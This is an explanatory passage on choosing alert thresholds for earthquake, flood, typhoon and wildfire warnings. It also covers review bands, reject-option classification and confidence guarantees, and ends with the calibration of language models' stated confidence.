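The areas are slightly larger than these numbers suggest, because the boundary for intensity 4 lies where the median prediction is 3.5, and the boundary for intensity 3 lies where it is 2.5 (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*).

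Public pressure has also lowered thresholds. In 2019, an early Los Angeles app, ShakeAlertLA, gave users no warning of two earthquakes in two days, and officials then lowered its threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 quakes in 2 days, no warning from ShakeAlertLA* (2019).

A low threshold also gives people more warning, which the simulation did not consider. People need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. A large earthquake grows as the fault breaks, so the first estimate of its magnitude is too low and the predicted area of shaking spreads over several seconds. The area where intensity 4 is predicted reaches 100 km from the epicentre once the estimated magnitude is 5.6, and the estimate in the first alert for a large earthquake is often already higher. The area for intensity 5 doesn't reach 100 km until the estimate is about 6.7, which typically takes another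 5 to 10 seconds. In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in 2022, places with very strong shaking could have had up to 17 seconds of warning at a threshold of 4, but at most 11 at a threshold of 5, before subtracting delivery delays.

McGuire and colleagues report that Android sends a silent notification at intensity 3 and a loud alert only at intensity 5. The higher threshold for the loud alert spares people noise over mild tremors, but the alert may arrive too late for those who need it.

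A low threshold also helps when the magnitude estimate stays too low. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through EPIC, the fastest of ShakeAlert's algorithms. For the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, EPIC's estimate peaked at 6.7. The estimate still grew fast enough that alerting at intensity 3 or 4 would have given places with shaking of intensity 6 or more up to 20 seconds of warning, after delivery delays. The full ShakeAlert system should do better, because it combines EPIC with two algorithms designed for larger ruptures.

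The drawback of a low threshold is a very large alert area. In a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, the area for intensity 4 extends about 300 km, compared with 120 km for intensity 5. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts on well over a million phones. Russell (2026) reports in *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* that most people in the Bay Area felt nothing, and CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026) mentions alerts as far south as Modesto. Robert de Groot, a USGS scientist, told Russell that the system had worked exactly as designed. By the reasoning above, he was right, because the low threshold that triggered alerts in Oakland also gave people near the epicentre more time.

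McGuire and colleagues think raising the minimum magnitude to about 5.5 could reduce alerts. First estimates in large earthquakes are usually above that already, so the change would reduce warning time for them only slightly. This seems to conflict with the simulation, in which small earthquakes with unexpectedly strong shaking cause most of the missed events. But Minson and colleagues count every time the shaking at one site exceeds a threshold, as a factory with fragile machines should. McGuire and colleagues are mainly concerned with large earthquakes that shake whole regions, and an agency trying to prevent deaths has good reason to give these more weight.

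### The alert pause

ShakeAlert's first magnitude estimate may use readings from only four stations. It tends to be too high for moderate earthquakes because the developers changed EPIC to let its estimates rise faster in large ones. An overestimate sends alerts to distant cities that are in no danger.

The developers address this with an alert pause. For the first five seconds after the initial alert, the system alerts only people within 100 km of the epicentre or the estimated fault rupture. It then uses the latest estimate to alert the full area. People close to the epicentre get a fast alert based on little data, while people further away wait for a better estimate.

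In May 2023, the first magnitude estimate for an earthquake near Prattville in northern California was 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the pause had kept unnecessary emergency alerts from going to Sacramento. In August 2023, the first estimate for a magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Ojai was 6.0, which fell to 5.7 during the pause. Without the pause, app alerts would have gone to San Diego, Fresno and Salinas. The pause also delays alerts in large earthquakes, but in replays of two magnitude 7.1 earthquakes, places more than 100 km away still had about 20 seconds or more before strong shaking.

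Within the 100 km, the overestimates remain. McGuire and colleagues have not explicitly corrected them, because a magnitude that is too high widens the alert area, as a lower threshold would, and so helps nearby places get alerts in time. They would prefer to make this a deliberate choice, prioritising speed near the epicentre and accuracy further out. Until then, the bias in ShakeAlert's magnitude estimates makes its effective threshold lower than the published numbers show.

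The developers track two measures to check that a new version of the software is not simply alerting more widely. The first is the share of places with strong shaking that would get at least 10 seconds of warning, and the second is, roughly, the share of emergency alerts that arrive before moderate shaking. Software that alerted everyone would do well on the first measure but badly on the second, because many alerts would go to places where moderate shaking never comes.

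### The Malibu alert

The pause cannot help people near the epicentre when the first estimate is right at a threshold. LAist's *Here's why you got an alert for the Malibu earthquake* describes an earthquake that ShakeAlert first estimated at magnitude 5.0, the minimum for Wireless Emergency Alerts. At about 7:30 in the morning, thousands of phones in Los Angeles sounded an alert with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. The estimate soon fell to 4.7. If the first estimate had been 4.7, the federal system would not have sent an alert, just as it had not for two earthquakes near Ontario, California, the weekend before. MyShake could still have sent one, because its minimum is 4.5.

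Such cases should be common even without the upward bias. Earthquakes of magnitude 4.7 are about four times as frequent as those of 5.3, so an estimate of 5.0 that is off by 0.3 is more likely to be too high than too low. Small earthquakes cause missed events when shaking is stronger than predicted and false alarms when the magnitude estimate is too high.

On 28 November 2026, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, and a magnitude 4.6 aftershock followed about two hours later (Ballinger, 2026, *Magnitude 5.0 earthquake rattles Southern California. Shaking continues with aftershocks*). The first was exactly at the threshold for Wireless Emergency Alerts, and the second was just above the threshold for MyShake. An error of 0.2 in either early magnitude estimate could have decided whether a phone sounded.

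## Flood, storm and fire warnings: fixed triggers or forecaster judgement

Forecasters can usually predict floods and typhoons days ahead, unlike earthquakes, and a wildfire may take hours to reach a town, so people have time to review a forecast before they act on it. They can also agree months in advance which forecast will trigger which action.

The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) releases aid money when a forecast passes a set level, called a trigger. Each plan covers one hazard in one country, and the fund sets the money aside and approves how aid agencies will spend it before the trigger is reached. Aid workers call this approach anticipatory action. By mid-November 2025, the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries (CERF, 2025). American tornado forecasters instead weigh the output of models against other evidence before deciding whether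 to warn.

### Warning levels and return periods

Whether warnings rely on fixed triggers or forecaster judgement, someone has to decide how much water counts as a flood. Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology sets a danger level, in metres, for its river gauges. This works like a harm threshold, but it requires a gauge and some knowledge of the harm the water does at each height.

Where those are missing, flood services can define a level by how rarely the river reaches it. A river reaches or exceeds its 1-in-2-year flow once every two years on average, and two years is that flow's return period. A 1-in-20-year flow has about a 5% chance of occurring in any given year. If the forecast and the return period come from the same model, some errors cancel out. A model that always overstates a river's flow by 20% also puts the 1-in-2-year flow 20% too high, so it can still show whether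 the forecast exceeds that level. But rarity is only a rough guide to harm, since a 1-in-2-year flow may stay within the banks in one valley and flood houses in the next.

AI has made forecasts available for many more rivers. Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, including on rivers without gauges, and flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. Governments, UN bodies and aid organisations can use the models and data in their own forecasts. Google also shows warnings to the public in its products, in partnership with official alert agencies in over 100 countries. The forecasts are advisory, so those who receive them still need a rule for when to act.

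### Choosing a trigger in Nepal

Nepal's plan for monsoon floods, agreed in 2021, covers the lower Karnali and Koshi river basins. Under the plan, CERF would release up to $6.7 million for cash and relief packages for more than 80,000 people. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* explains how its analysts designed the trigger. They used gauge records to list past floods and compared these with archived forecasts. For each possible trigger, they could count how often it would have released money before a flood, released money when no flood followed, or missed a flood. They chose the thresholds based on these counts and how they changed with lead time.

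The method relies on a small number of floods. Twenty years of forecasts contain about ten 1-in-2-year floods, so catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught by about ten percentage points. The same archive would contain only about two 1-in-10-year floods, so the lower threshold gives analysts more floods to count.

Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they look. With a single trigger, the agencies would have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on better evidence. The plan therefore has two:

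- The **readiness trigger** requires the 7-day forecast to show a 70% chance of exceeding the 1-in-2-year flow. CERF then transfers the money, but agencies may spend only about 3% of it, on tasks such as moving supplies and sending out early warnings.
- The **action trigger** requires the 3-day forecast to show the same 70% chance, or the river to pass the government's danger level. In either case the national department must also have issued an alert. Agencies may then spend the rest.

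The department can hold back the money by not issuing an alert, so this fixed trigger still leaves room for a national forecaster's judgement.

The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the cost-loss rule. An action threshold of 0.7 implies that a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a missed flood, which seems odd for cash grants that poor households can use even if the river stays low. The threshold may be high partly because it refers to a fairly common flow rather than a disaster. If one in five such flows did serious damage, a 70% chance of the flow would mean only a 14% chance of damage. A false alarm also leaves less money for the next flood. Neither reason explains why the readiness and action triggers share the same percentage. A false readiness trigger wastes at most 3% of the money, so it should need a much lower probability under the cost-loss rule.

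A flood tested the plan in October 2022, after the usual monsoon season. On 2 October the 7-day forecast for the Karnali passed the readiness threshold, and CERF released $3.2 million. Agencies spent $90,000 of it on warning messages, supplies for forward warehouses and coordination with local authorities. On 7 October the 3-day forecast passed the action threshold, and the department issued a flood bulletin. The river crossed the danger level and peaked on 9 October, so agencies had a week to prepare and two days to hand out cash and relief goods. They reached over 71,000 people by a preliminary count, which does not separate those helped before the peak from those helped afterwards.

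Archived forecasts for the Karnali's gauge at Chisapani had never reached the threshold four to seven days ahead, so the designers had warned that the action trigger might come without a readiness trigger. One success suggests that the archive was of little use for judging the long-range forecasts, though it does not show that they are reliable.

### The typhoon that stayed below the trigger

The Philippine plan for typhoons, endorsed in September 2021, failed within months. CERF would release up to $7.5 million if a forecast predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes. The forecast came from a machine-learning model built by 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross. The model uses a typhoon's predicted path, wind and rain to estimate the share of buildings the typhoon will damage in each municipality.

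In December 2021 Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes, killed hundreds of people and displaced millions, but the trigger released nothing. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and its Use in the Philippines* explains that the wind strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before landfall, and the forecasts did not show the scale of the damage until it was too late. Typhoon Goni had also strengthened rapidly just before landfall in 2020.

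A forecaster would have had the same problem as the fixed trigger. The South China Morning Post quoted a Philippine account of the storm's intensification that "it exceeded all our predictions". Other organisations did act early. *Data collection critical to disaster mitigation*, an opinion piece in the Inquirer, reports that non-governmental organisations used similar schemes before Rai.

The design of the trigger may still matter for such storms. One version, described by ReliefWeb, combined probability with severity. Three days before landfall, the forecast had to fall in a range from a 50% chance of 80,000 destroyed houses to a 95% chance of at least 5,000. Accepting a lower probability for a worse storm makes sense, but the cost-loss rule would accept one well below 50%. A 95% chance of losing 5,000 houses is an average loss of 4,750. If the money could help about 50,000 households,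 a storm that might destroy 80,000 houses would justify the same spending at a probability of around 10%.

A lower threshold for extreme storms would have helped with Typhoon Rai only if some of the forecasts had shown a small chance of extreme damage. It would also release money for many storms that never intensify.

### Adding judgement to a trigger

The peer review recommended planning for rapid intensification because it may occur routinely. The *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, has a trigger for storms that strengthen late.

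| Trigger | Timing | Condition | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 3 to 7 days before landfall | The typhoon could exceed 177 km/h and is heading for one of three regions | Once in 5.7 years |
| Action | At least 3 days before landfall | The predicted number of destroyed houses reaches the region's threshold | Once in 3.4 years |
| Observational | From 3 days before landfall until landfall | The national weather service reports a super typhoon, with winds of 185 km/h or more | Once in 4.5 years |

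The readiness trigger is rarer than the action trigger it is supposed to precede. Over 17 years, one would expect about three readiness triggers and five action triggers, so at least two of the action triggers would come without a readiness stage, which the plan allows for.

The agencies must again use judgement to apply the observational trigger. They meet to reach a consensus on the available information, and have to consider whether at least half of a region will lie within the damaging winds.

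Even the agencies that run a fixed trigger may describe the same activation differently. CERF released nearly $6 million under the new plan on 6 November 2025, three days before Super Typhoon Fung-wong, known locally as Uwan, made landfall. According to OCHA, in ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025), the storm had met the observational trigger, with a forecast peak of 195 km/h. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* reports instead that the forecast met the readiness trigger on 5 November and that 510's damage estimate met the action trigger a day later.

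The storm was also heading for two regions outside the plan. The agencies agreed that WFP would give out cash there, using the plan's triggers and $3.1 million of German money. WFP gave $73 per family and reached 210,000 people whom a strict reading of the plan would have left out.

### Forecasters and land managers deciding together

The US National Weather Service needs a request from another authority before it can issue a wildfire warning, because fire depends on terrain, vegetation and firefighting as well as weather. Forecasters and state forestry officials in Oklahoma and Texas have developed a way to decide together when to issue one. In June 2024 the Fire Weather Testbed of NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, invited people from other states to try it at a week-long event, which Baring, Hatchett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fire Weather Testbed Evaluations #002–004*.

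Four meteorologists and five land managers from California, Kansas, North Carolina and Florida took part. They formed one team per state and worked through seven real fires from 2020 to 2024, replayed in real time. Detections came from the Next Generation Fire System, AI software that searches satellite images for heat every one to five minutes, at a resolution of about 2 km.

A meteorologist checked each detection against the satellite images. If it looked real, the meteorologist texted the land manager the location and the weather forecast. The land manager then received simulated reports from firefighters on the ground and could decide at any time that a warning should go out. If the fire became as intense as earlier destructive fires in the region, the meteorologist could send a second message labelling it "potentially dangerous" and recommending a warning. This method thus had a threshold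 too, but crossing it led only to a recommendation, not an automatic warning. Once a team decided to warn, the meteorologist and the land manager agreed on the area, and the meteorologist issued the warning.

The teams issued 74 warnings, between two and three per team in each simulation. Officials had issued an estimated 36 or more joint warnings in real fires by the end of 2024. For an Oklahoma fire in March 2023, Baring and colleagues found that the teams' warning areas were similar in size to the real ones. The teams' areas extended further north, probably because the fire-spread model they had been given also erred northward and their judgement did not correct it.

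All nine participants strongly agreed that such warnings would help inform the public about the risk. They also agreed, at least somewhat, that the satellite system was more reliable than existing tools. These are opinions, and the evaluation did not measure whether joint decisions were faster or more accurate than decisions made another way. Baring and colleagues had chosen extreme fires, so a team that issued a warning was seldom wrong.

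The simulations contained no false detections, although these were among the participants' main worries. One land manager said that false positives "have to be absolutely minuscule", because no agency can spare crews for a fire that does not exist. Another pointed out that people in the southeast burn leaves and brush all the time. The satellite would be detecting real heat, but a text message about every brush pile would still be a false alarm for a fire crew.

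### What they wanted to know before acting

Participants asked for a measure of uncertainty with each detection, but the software may not be able to provide one. Baring and colleagues instead suggest local thresholds to help separate planned burns from dangerous fires. Land managers also wanted weather observations from near the fire and forecasts of where it would go. During outbreaks, they struggled to tell which message was newest. Seven of the nine agreed that the notification tool needed improvement, and both sides wanted a way to confirm that a message had arrived.

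Land managers saw little use for the satellite system's detections in California, which has cameras and 54 million mobile phones, but they saw value in the joint warnings.

Meteorologists and land managers disagreed on how to draw a warning area. Meteorologists are used to adding a margin for uncertainty, while land managers wanted tighter boundaries around the fire. They also differed on who should have the final say. Some land managers thought the weather service should be able to issue warnings without asking anyone, but the meteorologists generally wanted to consult land managers, as the experts on fire behaviour.

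On 12 March 2026 the same satellite system detected heat in Nebraska at about 1:40 p.m. Staff at Watch Duty, a non-profit that publishes wildfire information, had no witnesses or radio traffic to confirm a fire, so they waited until further detections showed the heat spreading with the wind. They alerted the county 13 minutes after the first detection, according to NOAA (2026). The heat came from the Morrill Fire, which became the largest in the state's history and travelled more than 65 miles by 9 p.m. At that average speed, a fire covers about two miles in 13 minutes. The human check delayed the warning, but an alert based on the first detection alone could have been about a burning brush pile.

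### The case for fixed triggers

Supporters of fixed triggers mainly cite speed. The United Nations reports that CERF released the money for Fung-wong within two minutes of confirming the activation. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* reports that funds arrived within hours of a flood trigger and that partners helped about 220,000 people within five days. Katch's *From Pilot to Policy* (2026) describes aid reaching Cuban communities days before Hurricane Melissa in 2025, whereas support could previously take more than six months.

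The trigger only partly explains these impressive numbers. The money was already in place, and the agencies had agreed on how to spend it. A forecaster with the same money and plans could presumably release the funds almost as quickly. The Philippine plan comes close to this, since agencies can meet to decide on the observational trigger and still draw on funds prepared in advance.

A stronger argument for fixed triggers is that people hesitate to issue warnings. Meteorologists at the testbed were uneasy about trusting their instincts on fire, and one land manager wanted to issue warnings very sparingly so that the public would take them seriously. An official who fears blame for a false alarm may keep waiting for a better forecast as the time to act runs out. With an agreed trigger, the official can point to the rule. But the rule has to be clear, and someone still has to confirm that the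 forecast has met it.

A trigger should also prevent bargaining during an emergency. One land manager at the testbed counted six levels of government in one state that would want a say in fire warnings. Agreeing on a trigger moves such disputes to a time when a delay does less harm. Some bargaining may remain, as it did in the Fung-wong activation over regions the plan had left out.

The United Nations also credits early action with saving lives. It compares 33 deaths from Fung-wong with 213 from Typhoon Kalmaegi, which struck the Philippines a few days earlier. This comparison is weak evidence because the storms hit different areas, and OCHA's *Philippines* (2025) attributes Kalmaegi's deaths to massive flooding in the Visayas. The authorities also evacuated about 1.5 million people before Fung-wong, which alone could explain much of the difference.

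### The case against them

Critics object that a forecast just below the trigger releases no money. In Nepal, a forecast probability of 69% would have released nothing under the readiness trigger, although it is practically the same as 70%. Any yes-or-no decision has this problem, including a forecaster's, but a forecaster can consider things that the trigger does not measure. Designers can soften the effect with several triggers, as in Nepal, where the agencies would lose preparation time but not the money if the readiness trigger were missed. They can also add a later trigger based on observations. This would release money for another storm like Rai, but perhaps only a day before landfall, when there is little time to use it.

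The other main objection is that fixed triggers ignore local knowledge. The Inquirer piece criticises the Philippine trigger for using only the typhoon's strength and path, and taking too little account of people's own risks and preparedness. This is a little unfair, because the 510 model was trained on past housing damage, but the model does not account for whether a village has a working shelter. Triggers based on wind speed also leave out rain, which can do as much harm.

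Some local knowledge can go into the trigger itself. The Philippine plan now has separate damage thresholds for each region, and Nepal's requires an alert from the national department. In Burkina Faso, Katch reports, three universities are studying how to combine local knowledge with scientific models. Building local knowledge into the trigger works for facts that change slowly, such as the quality of housing, but not for a bridge that collapsed yesterday or a farmer burning brush this afternoon.

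How much a false alarm matters depends on the action it triggers. If poor families receive cash for a flood that never comes, they still have the cash. Sending a fire crew to a brush pile helps nobody, so asking someone nearby first may be worth a few minutes' delay.

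## Predictions close to the threshold

The cost-loss rule compares two options, acting and not acting. Asking somebody to check first is a third option with its own cost, and adding it turns one threshold into two. Below the lower threshold nobody acts, and above the upper one the action goes ahead without a check. The scores in between form the review band, where asking a person has a lower average cost than immediately choosing to act or not act. In an advisory system a person takes the action anyway, so the review is an extra step before that decision, such as a call to a fire lookout or a second reading of a scan.

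### Deriving the review band

Suppose a missed fire costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2. Without reviews, the action threshold is 10 / (10 + 100), or 0.09. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right, so that a review costs 2 and nothing more. At probability p, not acting costs 100 × p on average and acting costs 10 × (1 − p). Asking is the cheapest option when

100 × p > 2 and 10 × (1 − p) > 2,

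which holds for every p between 0.02 and 0.80. If M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review, the band runs from R/M to 1 − R/F.

A review saves the most at a probability of 0.09, where acting and not acting each cost about 9.1 on average. If a review costs more than 9.1, it isn't worthwhile at any probability, so there is no review band.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

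Now let the reviewer be wrong in 10% of cases, whether or not there is a fire. Asking then costs the 2 for the review plus a tenth of what each error would cost:

2 + 0.1 × (100 × p + 10 × (1 − p)) = 3 + 9 × p.

This is less than 100 × p when p is above 0.03, and less than 10 × (1 − p) when p is below 0.37, so the band shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.37.

| Probability of fire | Not acting | Acting | Asking a perfect reviewer | Asking a reviewer who errs in 10% of cases |
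|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | 11.1 |

The upper end falls so far because a reviewer's "no fire" is no longer reliable enough to act on. Of 100 cases at a probability of 0.60, 60 are fires. The reviewer wrongly dismisses 6 of the fires and rightly dismisses 36 of the other 40 cases. So 6 of the 42 dismissed cases, or 14%, are fires, which is still above the action threshold of 0.09. The crew should go whatever the reviewer says, so there is no point in asking. With this reviewer, the same is true at every probability above 0.47, even if the review is free.

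The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A cautious reviewer who misses only 2% of fires but confirms 30% of false alarms is worth asking when the predicted probability of fire is between about 0.05 and 0.56. This reviewer makes more mistakes on most days, but their "no fire" is more reliable, so the range extends to higher probabilities.

Doctors have long made the same calculation, with a diagnostic test in place of the reviewer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* calculates both ends of the band from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this calculation leads to too little testing when it treats a graded result as a yes or no. Similarly, a reviewer who can give a graded answer, such as "probably not, but look again in ten minutes", is worth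 consulting more often than the formula suggests.

### Chow's rule

The midpoints of the first two bands are 0.41 and 0.20, both below 0.5. With the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases, a score of 0.5 calls for action without a review, even though the system seems most uncertain there. A case with a score of 0.05 should go to that reviewer, although the score looks like a confident "no".

The habit of looking around 0.5 fits a special case of an old result. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline cases to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Under Chow's rule, in the general form given by *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If both errors cost 1 and abstaining costs c, the rule rejects every case with a probability between c and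 1 − c, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). At c = 0.2 the band is 0.2 to 0.8. It is symmetrical around 0.5 only because the two errors cost the same. With costs of 100, 10 and 2, Chow's rule gives the band for the perfect reviewer.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds that one can calculate the error rate from how many cases the rule rejects at each threshold, without checking the outcomes. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, because the calculation relies on them for how often each answer will be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that separate thresholds for each class do better than Chow's rule when the probabilities contain errors. An operator who doubts the scores' accuracy should therefore use past cases to fit the two ends of the band separately.

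### Error rate and coverage

Many researchers use selective prediction, which leaves out costs and measures how often the system is right on the cases it doesn't defer. They rank cases by confidence, let the system decide the ones with the highest confidence, and plot the error rate on those cases against coverage, the share of all cases that the system decides.

In the invented month of 1,000 smoke patches, suppose the program answers "fire" for scores of 0.5 and 0.8 and "no fire" for the rest. It misclassifies 70 patches, or 7%. If it defers the 20 patches scored 0.5 and the 100 scored 0.3, coverage falls to 88% and the error rate on the patches it still answers falls to 3.4%.

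That result looks better than it is, because 20 of the 30 remaining errors are missed fires, including 13 among the 130 patches scored 0.1. On the curve, these patches count as confident answers. At the costs above, a perfect reviewer could check all 130 for 260 and prevent misses that would cost 1,300. A curve that counts both types of error equally is biased towards 0.5, like Chow's symmetrical rule, so it is a poor guide when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

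Raising the confidence threshold may lower accuracy. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that this never happens if, and only if, no range of confidence has a higher accuracy than all the cases above it. An operator can check this condition on past cases before relying on deferral.

### Close calls and unfamiliar cases

A prediction can be uncertain because its probability, though reliable, lies near the threshold, or because the case is so unlike the training data that the score means little. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining to predict in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection.

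Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, describe two borderline predictions from intensive care. Their model gave both patients a 0.427 probability of staying longer than 72 hours. A 94-year-old with normal kidney function did not stay that long, while a 59-year-old with very poor kidney function who was on a drug to support blood pressure did. If the probability is calibrated, some patients who receive it will stay longer than 72 hours and others will not. More training data of the same kind may not separate the two groups, because the model's inputs may lack the information that distinguishes them.

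A prediction close to the threshold calls for new information, provided that it could move the probability across the threshold. Another camera angle might do this, as might a second opinion from a reviewer who can see something the system did not use. A reviewer who looks at the same hazy picture may be no better able to judge it. Waiting for the next observation is also a kind of review, but it reduces lead time. California's cameras complete a rotation every two minutes, so waiting for one more picture does little harm unless the fire is moving fast. In an earthquake there is no time to wait. If no further information is available, acting and not acting are almost equally good choices near the threshold, so it is better to choose quickly than to agonise.

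Unfamiliar cases have different causes from close calls. Hendrickx and colleagues list gaps in the training data, broken sensors, deliberate deception and gradual change in the world. The model can give such a case any score, including 0.001 or 0.99, so a review band will not reliably catch it. Their survey describes a separate check that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the model. This check works with any model, but it cannot detect close calls because that requires the model's output.

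Another picture from the same camera does not help much if the program misreads everything of that kind, as it once did with steam from the Geysers. In that case, the second opinion should come from somebody who can judge the case without the score, or from a different type of sensor. If neither is available in time, the operator needs a default agreed in advance, normally the choice that would be less harmful if wrong. If a miss is weighted at 100 and a false alarm at 10, the default is to act unless there is good reason to think the real probability is below 0.09.

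Detecting an unfamiliar case is hardest when the change is gradual. Doku distinguishes missing data from drift, in which old data no longer describe the present. A count of past observations is a good signal of confidence when data are sparse, but by that count a river gauge with forty years of records would look just as trustworthy the year after a dam was built upstream. On film ratings split by date, deferring the cases with the fewest observations worked no more consistently than deferring at random. Disagreement among several models was a better signal but did not solve the problem.

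Disaster-warning designs often handle all low-confidence predictions the same way. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a system that sends a municipal operator any recommendation whose confidence falls below a set level, along with the data sources and a measure of uncertainty. Lim does not test where that level should be. The sources and uncertainty measure could help the operator tell whether the case is a close call or an unfamiliar one.

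Deferring every doubtful prediction also carries risk. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) point out that a system that abstains too readily can delay care. They want developers to track both recommendations issued on weak evidence and sound recommendations that were withheld.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator may prefer to set a limit on the error rate and derive the confidence threshold from it. If the operator picks the lowest threshold that kept the error rate on past cases within the limit, that threshold may have met the limit by chance. A threshold with a finite-sample guarantee includes a margin for this, which depends on the number of past cases.

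Yu and colleagues first choose an error budget, for example 10%, and an acceptable chance of picking a threshold that exceeds it, here 5%. They then take a calibration sample, a set of cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model. For each of 26 candidate thresholds, from 0.50 to 1.00, they count the errors among the cases above it and test whether the true error rate could still exceed the budget. Testing 26 thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each test has to meet a stricter limit of 5% / 26, or about 0.2%. They use the lowest threshold that passes. If none passes, the system settles no cases by itself.

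With a probability of at least 95%, the error rate among the cases that the system settles will then be within the budget. This holds for any model, even one with badly calibrated scores, although a poor model may settle no cases. Because of the margin, a threshold for a 10% budget needs at least 60 cases above it to pass, even if the model was right about all of them.

The main assumption is that future cases come from the same population as the calibration sample, so the guarantee does not cover drift or unfamiliar cases. It also does not specify how many cases the system will settle.

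### Explanation quality and guarantees in intensive care

Yu and colleagues set out to test a different idea, that a system that gives good explanations should need less confidence to go without human review. Their trust score weighted confidence at 0.60, explanation quality at 0.24 and agreement with medical guidelines at 0.16. Better explanations also lowered the threshold the score had to reach.

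The researchers tested the trust score on 1,000 intensive-care patients whom the model had not seen, predicting whether each would stay longer than 72 hours. The model was wrong about 222 of them. Using the trust score to defer 235 predictions left 141 errors among the rest. Deferring the 235 least confident predictions instead left 140 errors, and the two rules agreed on 99.4% of decisions. When the researchers fitted the score's weights to the data, confidence received all the weight.

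This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because the measure of explanation quality hardly varied from patient to patient and so could not have changed many decisions. Three physicians also rated 50 explanations from a related model, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the computed quality. But some of those explanations were faulty, for example describing normal temperatures as fever, and the physicians knew how each case had turned out. In this study, the measure added almost nothing to confidence, but one that picked out individual mistakes might still be useful, because 64% of the model's errors were confident enough to pass the default rule.

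The guaranteed threshold made a much larger difference. The default rule settled 77% of the length-of-stay predictions, with an error rate of 18.4%. The guaranteed rule, with an error budget of 20%, settled only 15% on average. The researchers randomly split the patients 1,000 times, half for calibration and half for evaluation, and no threshold passed in about half of the splits.

A rule with an observed error rate of 18.4% can fail a 20% budget because the calibration sample is too small to show with enough confidence that the true rate is below 20%. In a sample of 500, the default rule would settle about 380 cases and get about 70 wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, a result at least that good would still occur more than one time in five. To pass the test, the observed rate would have to be around 14%. A larger sample would narrow the gap between that passing rate and the budget, and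 Yu and colleagues expect it would let the system settle more cases.

For deaths in hospital, the guaranteed rule settled 86% to 97% of predictions with an error budget of 10%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the procedure separates models that can work without review from models that cannot. However, only about one patient in ten died, so predicting survival for everyone would have produced an error rate of around 10% while missing every death. The guarantee covers missed deaths and false predictions of death together. Where missed events matter most, the budget should apply to them separately, which would require many more past cases that include deaths.

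### The stated confidence of language models

A language model will give a confidence figure when asked, but whether that figure is reliable enough to use with a threshold depends on the model and even on the wording of the question.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time. Recalibration could correct scores that are uniformly too high, but almost all of this model's scores fell between 90% and 100%, so a threshold can do little to separate its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores, and was close to calibrated on clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

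The gap between predicted and actual success can be far larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, so a calibrated model would have settled about 62 of them, but it settled 10. The test included only problems with high estimates, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model's low estimates are.

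*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, and that more reasoning generally improved calibration. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the worst in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's most recent. An operator who switches to a new model therefore has to recheck the threshold.

Rewording the question can have the same effect as switching models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Changing the question "Does the patient require immediate care?" to explicitly exclude urgent cases that were not life-threatening raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 97%. Across five models, the change cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers,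 to a third or a quarter of its original value. Another model had a very low calibration error of 0.025 because it answered "no" to 85% of cases, but it missed two thirds of the most urgent emergencies.

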